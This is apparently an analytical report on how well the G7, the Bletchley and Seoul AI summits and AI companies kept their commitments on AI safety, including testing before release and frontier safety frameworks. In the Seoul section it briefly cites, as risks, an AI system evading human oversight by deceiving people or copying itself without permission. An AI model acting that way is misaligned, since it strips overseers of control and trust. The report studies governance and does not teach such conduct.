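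Kirton's 92 per cent is the average of only the first four scores in the table. Adding the three later ones lowers it only slightly, to 91 per cent. But that average covers just seven of more than 100 promises, and the group did not choose the seven at random, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Kirton's average is also sensitive to a single low score. The lowest score for any commitment made at Kananaskis was 31 per cent, for a promised roadmap on critical minerals. If the Hiroshima commitment had scored 31 per cent instead of 100, Kirton's average would have been 75 per cent, which is below the all-subject figure.

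The comparison with 78 per cent is also slightly unfair, because that average includes earlier decades, when scores were generally lower. A fairer comparison is with other commitments from the same summit. AI commitments scored 21 points higher than these in 2019, but only four points higher in both 2021 and 2023, two in 2024 and eight in 2025. AI commitments therefore seem to score somewhat better than others, though usually by less than Kirton's 14-point gap. Digital technology commitments as a whole do not share this advantage, as Scott reports an average of 74 per cent across the 22 that were scored.

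### What would have counted as failure

In the commitment that scored 100 per cent for 2023, G7 leaders tasked the relevant ministers with setting up the Hiroshima AI process through a G7 working group, so that discussions on generative AI could take place by the end of that year. The ministers were to work "in an inclusive manner" and with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

The G7 could have failed only by setting up no working group, or by setting one up and then holding no discussions for seven months. Neither was likely, since the leaders were giving instructions to their own ministers. To its credit, the commitment almost certainly had an effect. Without the summit there would have been no Hiroshima process, and the ministers did more than the commitment required by producing a code of conduct. But a full score for holding talks is no evidence that any government changed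 how it deals with AI at home. Hazra and Bisagni's report does not include this commitment among its 20, so it does not show how anyone arrived at 100 per cent. The digital commitment it does include, which scored 94 per cent, was to increase trust in the "digital ecosystem" and counter authoritarian influence.

Even governments that disagree can easily keep a promise to talk. In 2023 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, promised "further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) gave China, Canada, France and Germany +1 each on this commitment.

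The 2019 commitment was even looser. The leaders said they would "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". Byrd's report divided this into four parts: exploring ways to understand AI better, exploring ways to share results, exploring ways to share best practices, and supporting international best practices. A government needed to act on three of the four for full marks, and setting up a working group or funding research could count as exploring. It would have scored −1 only if it acted on one part or none, and it's hard to imagine a large rich country doing so little in the 14 months the report covers. The report's first piece of evidence for Canada was the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France announced on 26 August 2019, the day before the scoring period began.

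The 2024 commitment looks harder to keep, because leaders said they would try to make sure that AI makes working life more inclusive and gives people equal chances. Under the scoring rules in Rudolph and MacKellar, compliance depended on the number and strength of a government's actions, not on whether opportunities became more equal. Four "strong actions", such as a training programme or research funding, earned a +1. One to three strong actions earned a 0, as did four or more weak ones, such as attending meetings or expressing support. A government that only attended four meetings about AI and fair access to work could have scored a 0, which is equivalent to 50 per cent.

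Seven members scored +1 and France scored 0. Canada's evidence included a partnership with the research institute Mila on a data strategy for the cultural sector, which has little obvious connection to equal opportunities at work. The American score required the most judgement. In January 2025 the new Trump administration repealed President Biden's main executive order on AI, and in April it rescinded a memorandum on how federal agencies use AI. Under the rules, cancelling a relevant programme could count as acting against the commitment. The analysts decided that neither step reversed a policy on inclusion, and gave weight to Trump's April order on AI education. That reading is defensible, but a −1 for the United States would have lowered the overall score from 94 to 81 per cent.

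Volunteers make these judgements and show their evidence. The chapter names one analyst each for Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, working under a lead analyst and a compliance director, and editors review the report. The weak point is the category of "strong action", which is loose enough that two careful people could disagree about what counts.

The method can detect failure. The average American score across all 20 commitments from 2024 fell from 95 per cent in the interim report to 75 per cent in the final one, after the change of administration. At Kananaskis, one of the leaders' most specific promises, to develop a critical minerals roadmap with minimum criteria, got the lowest score, while "We are determined to enhance border management and enforcement" got 100 per cent. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that high compliance often reflects easy promises. But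 specific promises can also score well. In 2024 the leaders promised Ukraine about $50 billion in loans by the end of the year, and every member scored +1.

### Actions that governments had already planned

Counting only what happens after a summit excludes measures that governments have already completed, but still counts the later stages of measures they had already decided on. The evidence for the EU's score on AI at work includes its AI Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023 and which came into force on 1 August 2024, less than two months after the Apulia summit. The evidence for Canada includes its AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 with money from that April's budget.

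Official lists of what members did after Kananaskis also include measures that governments had begun before the summit. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists 196.9 billion yen (about $1.3 billion) in Japan's 2025 budget and an AI law that Japan enacted in May 2025, the month before the summit. A G7 list of national measures includes the United States' AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January 2025. The summit may have led officials to expand or speed up their plans, but the lists provide no evidence that it did.

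The commitment on small firms makes the problem worse because a government can "sustain" its investment by carrying on as before. All six members with a +1 could therefore have earned it without the summit changing anything. Scoring similar countries outside the G7, such as South Korea and Australia, over the same months would test this. If they did about as much for small firms without having promised anything, the G7 commitment probably made little difference. The research group scores only members, so its reports don't include this comparison.

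Other promises made at Kananaskis would have been better tests of compliance. The leaders told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025, and ministers meeting in Toronto produced one in October. The leaders also promised to publish a "blueprint" on AI adoption for small firms, which Canada developed with input from the other members and G7 ministers welcomed in December. Anyone can check that both documents exist, and they probably would not exist without the summit. But both are meant for governments to use later, and the energy plan contains 21 further commitments by Kirton's count.

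Kirton's conclusion is therefore fair for promises to set up groups and write papers. The G7 keeps these promises reliably and would have little reason to do so without a summit. The evidence that summits change what governments do "back home" is much weaker.

### From risk to adoption, and back to security

The G7 leaders' AI commitments focused less on risk at the 2025 Canadian summit than at the 2018 one. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments in 2018 dealt with risks, and eight promoted gender equality. In 2025, only eight of the 47 in the AI statement recognised any risk, and one promoted gender equality. The 2018 count seems to define risk broadly, since the leaders also promised that year to promote the use of AI by small companies and to encourage investment. Still, the focus did shift towards using AI. At Kananaskis in 2025, the leaders wanted small firms to go "from being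 AI-aware to being AI-powered". They also launched a competition to find uses for AI in public services and planned a network for governments to share their AI tools.

None of the seven scored commitments required a government to reduce a severe risk from frontier AI. They suit governments that already want more AI in their economies. The scores therefore don't show how well the G7 keeps harder promises, such as one to make a company delay or restrict a product.

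Security returned to the agenda in 2026, under France's presidency. Digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and issued a declaration that covered digital technology broadly, with particular attention to young people (G7, 2026). According to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026), the declaration also stressed that AI systems must be secure against misuse.

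The leaders took this further at their summit in Evian on 15–17 June. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that they promised in a joint statement to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They said they would instruct finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Members will probably comply, because this instruction to officials is much like the one that scored 100 per cent in 2023.

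The leaders at Evian also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give other countries access to advanced American models from companies such as Anthropic. This would be much more substantial cooperation than a shared assessment, because the United States would be giving its partners something they want and cannot easily get elsewhere. It could also threaten to withdraw that access, which is leverage that most G7 promises on AI have lacked. But the leaders were still discussing the idea, so there was no commitment to comply with.

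Digital ministers met again online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The statement covers security flaws and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over AI systems, as well as deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and the statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

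The most concrete idea was a dedicated high-level group, which ministers considered as one option but did not decide to create. The G7 already has four working groups that deal with parts of the problem, bringing together digital officials, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and central banks, and diplomats. If a new model suddenly made it much easier to attack banks, all four might have to respond, and a high-level group could coordinate them. If ministers do create it, that will be good evidence that the G7 had an effect, because no government would set up a G7 coordinating group on its own. The group's usefulness would depend on whether members shared information they would rather keep to themselves.

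The ministers limited the AI security discussion to G7 members and the OECD. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for a separate session on protecting young people online. A small group may find it easier to exchange sensitive information about models. However, the chair's statement describes the risks as global, and the G7 can't coordinate a response to a Chinese model with the Chinese government, which is best placed to regulate the model's developer.

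On 9 November the French government hosted another meeting on AI security. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined online and warned about cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also said that Japan aims to host an AI summit at an early date. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, could then take its ideas to a wider group of governments, though Switzerland is already due to host the next summit, in June 2027.

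## Bletchley Park 2023: the first summit and its declaration

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. China, which is not in the G7, attended, as did the companies that build the most advanced models.

Some of those companies had helped bring about the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 suggested a London summit on AI ethics. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to discuss whether AI might threaten human survival, and argued that Britain could lead an international meeting. Sunak announced the summit the next month.

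### A narrow agenda and a short guest list

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, limits the summit's discussions mainly to frontier AI and two kinds of risk. The first is misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and the second is loss of control over advanced systems. It leaves misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and to bodies already working on them, including the OECD and the Hiroshima process.

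Officials planned for about 100 people, and about 150 came. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said numbers were limited because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Nine days before the summit opened, Byline Times (2023) complained that the public still could not find out who was coming or "who's being left out in the cold".

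The UK government had published the list of attendees by 31 October. It names 27 governments besides Britain's, 46 universities and civil society groups, seven international organisations, and 40 companies and industry bodies. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States. The list included critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions, which is perhaps unsurprising given that the summit had excluded mass automation from its scope.

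China was the most disputed guest. Hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party opposed the invitation, while Sunak's team thought any agreement without China would mean far less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Nobody was sure Beijing would accept, but it did, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, attended. Alibaba and Tencent were also on the guest list.

Naím's rule of inviting the countries with the largest share of the problem supports Sunak's decision to invite China, which has some of the leading developers. It does not explain the invitations to Rwanda or the Philippines. Britain seems to have wanted a group small enough for a conversation but varied enough that nobody could call it a rich countries' club.

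### What the declaration recognises and what it resolves

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Chile endorsed it although it was not on the published guest list. New Zealand was on the list but did not endorse the declaration until October 2024. The UK government released the text on the first day of the summit, so officials must have negotiated most of it beforehand.

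The strongest passages of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describe the problem. The attending governments recognise the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They mention misuse and "unintended issues of control", and admit that nobody fully understands what these models can do. They also affirm that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

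The declaration's promises are much weaker. Governments say "we resolve" four times: to work together for responsible AI, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and extend it to more countries, to support a network of scientific research, and to keep up a global dialogue and continue research. A separate agenda lists what their cooperation "will focus on". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, and one of them applies to whether governments act on frontier risks at all.

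These are the phrases that somebody could try to check later:

| Phrase in the declaration | What one could check | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| "meeting again in 2024" | Whether a second summit took place that year | Nothing: it did, in Seoul |
| "broaden it with further countries" | Whether more governments joined | One new member is enough, and New Zealand joined |
| "sustain an inclusive global dialogue" | Whether meetings continued, and with whom | No definition of "inclusive" |
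| "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | Whether a network exists and who belongs to it | Governments promise only to "support" it |
| "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" | Whether governments accept a common account of the risks | No test of agreement |
| "risk-based policies across our countries" | Whether each endorser has a policy on frontier AI | Policies may differ with "national circumstances" |
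| "increased transparency by private actors" | Whether developers publish more than in 2023 | No baseline or minimum |
| "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" | Whether test methods exist and governments use them | Nobody decides what is appropriate |
| "developing relevant public sector capability" | Whether governments hired people who can test models | No number of staff or budget |
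| "continue research on frontier AI safety" | Whether research went on | Almost any project counts |

Only the first of these has a date, and governments merely "look forward" to it. In Downs and colleagues' terms the declaration is shallow, because a government could comply with nearly all of it without changing what it was already doing. The phrase about risk-based policies would require the most change, since many endorsers had no policy on frontier AI in 2023, but it sets no deadline.

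### The understanding on testing before release

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. It included the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, as well as the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part. Britain had brought China into the general declaration but kept it out of the more specific text on testing, which refers to cooperation between governments "with aligned interests".

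Even the more specific text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is cautious. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in their ability to run tests, and will "plan to collaborate" and to share results where this is safe. Participants also acknowledge that new models should be assessed both before and after release, but no company promises to hand over a model, and the text sets no minimum testing period.

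The UK government, which hosted the summit, described the outcome in stronger terms the same day. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that a number of countries and the leading companies agreed that governments would lead tests of upcoming models before release. It adds that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and that Britain welcomed their commitments to let its new institute test models before release. Someone who read only the summary would have expected Britain to get access to every major model before its release.

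The statement also divides the work by country. Governments recognise a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and most frontier models are developed in the United States. Governments elsewhere remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, but the statement does not entitle them to early access.

### Results that were already on their way

Several announcements came within days of the summit, but the talks at Bletchley did not cause all of them. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. It required American developers to report training runs and safety tests for systems more advanced than any then in existence. The summit's date may still have given White House staff a deadline for the order.

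Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November by converting a taskforce it had set up earlier that year with £100 million. The taskforce was originally meant to help Britain develop and adopt AI models. Sunak's government turned it towards safety at about the time it announced the summit, and because the same people made both decisions, we will probably never know which led to the other. The United States announced its own institute during the summit. It may have chosen that week for the audience, but it might have created the institute without the summit.

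The evidence that the summit had an effect is stronger for the companies' safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published theirs on 27 October. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged developers to publish them before the summit, and seven rivals are unlikely to have picked the same day by chance. The summit probably changed what the companies published, or at least when they published it, though this is a smaller effect than changing how they built their models.

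Two other results almost certainly depended on the meeting. The countries present backed a report on the science of frontier AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits, the first within six months.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety in June 2023, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). On access to unreleased models, the summit could therefore at most make these three companies' promise firmer or more public. It had more room to change the conduct of Meta, Microsoft and the others.

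### Access before release, 2024 to 2026

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. Within months Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given it pre-release access. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta objected to separate tests in every country and said his company dealt mainly with the American institute.

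These companies had not breached the testing statement, which contains no promise of access, but if the chair's summary was accurate, some of them had broken a promise. Other evidence also complicates Politico's account. Ritchie and colleagues quote Clark praising the institute for running large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gave it a model, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports "several pre-deployment tests" since November 2023. Outsiders could not settle the matter, because companies and governments keep details of unreleased models secret.

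Clearer promises came later, through a different process. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving the American institute access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026 with the institute's successor, which had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Microsoft also reached an agreement with Britain.

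The British government doesn't publish a full record, so the evidence for 2025 is patchy. Google DeepMind let the institute test Gemini 3 before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested. There may be good security reasons for this, but it means outsiders can't work out a compliance rate.

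On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute for testing. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, which seems to conflict with the reports about Claude 3. About a week earlier, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

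Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners got access. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

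The request contradicted the spirit of Bletchley more than its wording, since the testing statement had already put each government in charge of models developed at home. It also showed that the companies had little at stake in their understanding with Britain. In June the US government had used export restrictions to cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models, and Britain had no comparable power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but points out that it relies on developers' goodwill. That goodwill has produced a good deal of testing over three years, but it could not outweigh a request from the companies' own government.

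### One text for China and the United States

Defenders of the summit mostly point to who endorsed the declaration. Ritchie and colleagues call it a landmark, the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the summit "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a contributor to an online forum gave the wording "maybe B+", noting that it stopped short of AI takeover or human extinction, but was much more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that endorsed it.

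This is a fair defence, but agreeing that a danger exists is different from agreeing on what to do about it. China and the United States could both endorse the declaration because it required nothing of either. It still gave officials in both countries a shared description of the risks at a time when they agreed on little else about technology. The unity was fragile, though, and China did not endorse the main declaration at Seoul six months later.

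Critics also objected to the summit's subject. Weeks before the meeting, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to look beyond frontier AI, and many participants made the same point at the summit. They wanted governments to tackle election interference, crime, bias and inequality as urgently as future risks. Britain could answer that two days were too few to cover everything and that other bodies were already dealing with these problems. It also announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support responsible AI in Africa. But leaving a subject to other bodies helps only if those bodies act, and the Hiroshima code, which covers some of the same harms, is voluntary too.

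The promises were vague partly by choice. Several participants said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and some suggested that governments might treat certain models as dangerous until proven safe. They left these ideas to later summits. Peter Kyle, then the opposition Labour Party's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules for companies developing powerful AI. Labour won power in July 2024, but in December 2026 its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he feared that if Britain legislated alone it might lose access to models developed abroad.

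## Seoul 2024: company safety pledges and what became of them

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second AI summit in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. It produced three main texts. In the most demanding one, sixteen AI developers promised to publish rules for managing severe risks from their most advanced models before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Publication by a deadline is something anyone can check, unlike almost everything in the Bletchley Declaration.

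### Three texts with different endorsers

On the first day, the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. Much of the declaration requires little of governments. For example, the leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create AI safety institutes, so a government could comply by carrying on as before. An annex announced plans for a network of those institutes.

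Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement on the second day. China took part in the discussions in person but did not endorse the statement, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had endorsed the company safety pledges the day before.

The companies' pledges are called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first 16 endorsers included most of the leading Western developers, along with Samsung and Naver from South Korea and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The American companies Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has listed the additional companies since 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

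### The ministers' promise to work on thresholds

The ministers' most specific promise was to work with companies and researchers to "identify thresholds" at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for Paris. Britain announced this in firmer terms, saying that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", although the ministers' text does not call the thresholds shared. Britain's summary at Bletchley had similarly gone further than the statement on testing.

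The ministers named two abilities that could make an AI system a severe risk. It might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This was more detailed than the Bletchley text, but it did not set a threshold, such as how much help with a weapon is too much.

Governments do not appear to have published a joint answer before Paris or since. The thresholds that existed by the Paris summit were the companies' own, and companies still measure different things. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes them side by side in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world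 without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model that gave novices real help could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's, if a rival's model already gave them the same help.

Two newer sets of rules, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law, expect developers to have thresholds but let them choose the level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, proposed "red lines" for dangerous abilities in July 2025. These are a voluntary model for developers. The ministers' promise thus appears to have produced no common threshold in more than two years. Because they called it only an ambition, it is hard to say that anyone broke it.

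### What the companies promised

The companies' text is much more precise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, has eight numbered paragraphs, which come down to five steps:

1. Assess the risks of each frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company can reduce it. Explain how the company chose them, and check how close each model is.
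3. Say which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft.
4. Set out what will happen if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below it, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish a safety framework that shows all this before the Paris summit. Afterwards, tell the public how the company is applying it and what part, if any, outsiders play.

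Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. It tests its new model and finds that the model can do this. The company adds filters to block such requests, then has experts try to get around them. If the experts fail, the company can release the model. If they keep succeeding and the company has no better safeguard, it must hold the model back.

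The company makes every judgement in this example. It chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the filters are good enough. The text encourages the company to consult its home government and independent evaluators, but does not give them a veto. The company can also withhold commercially sensitive information, and can change its approach if it publicly explains why.

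The definition of frontier AI also gives companies a way to avoid their pledges, because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that trails its rivals can argue that it has no such model. OpenAI used a version of this argument in 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that its own reasoning models were more capable.

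Step 4 was still the deepest promise, in Downs and colleagues' sense, that any of these summits had produced. A company that keeps it may have to leave an expensive AI model unused while a competitor sells a similar one. The pledge has no penalty for breaking it, so their tariff model predicts that companies would keep the parts that require little of them and abandon Step 4.

The same document lists eight "best practices", including red-teaming, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content. These require almost nothing new, as they match the eight promises that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. Ten of the 20 Seoul endorsers had already made those promises.

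### Who published a framework

METR's index of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed 12 in March 2025 and the same 12 in December 2025.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published their first after it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 9 |
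| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance but included no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. Counting only full frameworks, 12 of the 20 endorsers (60 per cent) kept the promise to publish. Some of the 12 did not fully meet the deadline. xAI, for example, published a draft in February 2025 and finished it in August.

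The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test in its own tracker of the pledge. It reported on 19 February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies had not fully met the pledge, and gave Mistral, Meta and xAI as examples. Meta and xAI are both on METR's list, but the two counts do not really conflict, because METR checked whether a framework existed and The Midas Project checked whether it contained what the company had promised.

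American endorsers were much more likely to publish a framework. Nine of the 11 did, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. None of the three Chinese endorsers did. Mistral, France's best-known developer, missed the deadline, which was set for the Paris summit.

Lack of staff may explain one or two of these cases. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's employees two months before Seoul, and Inflection no longer competed at the frontier. But Magic, a small start-up, published a framework, so being small is a weak excuse. For the Chinese companies, a likelier reason is that their own government's wishes matter more to them than a promise made to Britain and South Korea. In December 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, 17 Chinese companies endorsed separate safety commitments, including testing before release, under a state-backed industry alliance. The 17 included Alibaba and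 DeepSeek, which have never endorsed the Seoul text.

The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine large developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. It found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline. The index does not cover the other four companies that had published nothing. Mistral has endorsed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to send a framework to the regulator, so it may have written one without publishing it. That would satisfy the EU but would not meet Mistral's Seoul pledge to publish a framework.

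### What the frameworks contain

A company could publish a framework that left out the hardest part of the pledge. According to METR, six of the 12 frameworks include conditions for halting deployment of a model and conditions for halting development. The table below shows METR's findings alongside quality scores from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI.

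| Company | Overall score | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
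| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

On a generous reading, six of the 20 endorsers had published the conditions for halting that the pledge asks for. METR checked only whether such conditions were present, and many of them are loosely worded.

Stelling and colleagues gave each framework a mark from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance inside the company. Criteria within an area have different weights, but the four areas count equally towards the overall score. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in the four areas, which gave it 34 per cent overall. One researcher marked each area first, and two others reviewed all the marks. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

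Anthropic's framework scored highest, with 34 per cent of the points, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers drew their criteria from long-established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they say low marks may be natural in a young field. The scores therefore don't show what share of its Seoul promises each company kept. The differences between companies are more damaging than the low marks, because a framework that copied the best passage any of the 12 companies had written on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

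Companies scored lowest in some of the areas that the pledge covers directly. They promised thresholds clear enough for someone to assess whether a model had crossed them. But all 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, mostly because they used words like "severe" without saying what would count. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 per cent, because companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. They did better on saying who decides whether a model goes ahead, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50 per cent. In most cases, a senior executive decides and no independent body can object.

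The study describes its own limits. It grades documents, so a careless company that writes well scores higher than a careful one that writes little. It also checks whether a threshold exists, but not whether it is any good. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

An earlier study of different promises gives some idea of how well companies keep commitments that don't ask them for a document. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst by far on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

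The scores of 53 for the White House promises and 18 for the Seoul ones don't show that companies kept the first set better, because the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for any adequate evidence that a company had done something, while SaferAI compared frameworks with the standards of a nuclear plant. The zeros on security are also ambiguous, because companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret and some of the 16 hardly develop models at all. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the White House promises as much as the companies. They say the promises were vague, applied equally to firms with very different businesses, and included no way of telling the public whether anyone had kept them.

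The Seoul pledge corrected part of this by requiring companies to produce a document by a set date. People could then name the companies that had failed to deliver, which nobody could do with confidence for the White House promises. But companies could still decide for themselves what the document had to contain.

### Frameworks that companies later weakened

Several companies have since loosened their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared versions line by line for two of these companies. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside testers check its safeguards, but the final version, from August, says only that it "may" provide them with unredacted documents. The final version also dropped the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. xAI gave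 no clear reason for removing the thresholds, though it may have had one unrelated to Grok 4's results.

The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, also from 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. The second version had no such provision. The third version also refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead of the three internal councils that the second named as having a role in safety decisions.

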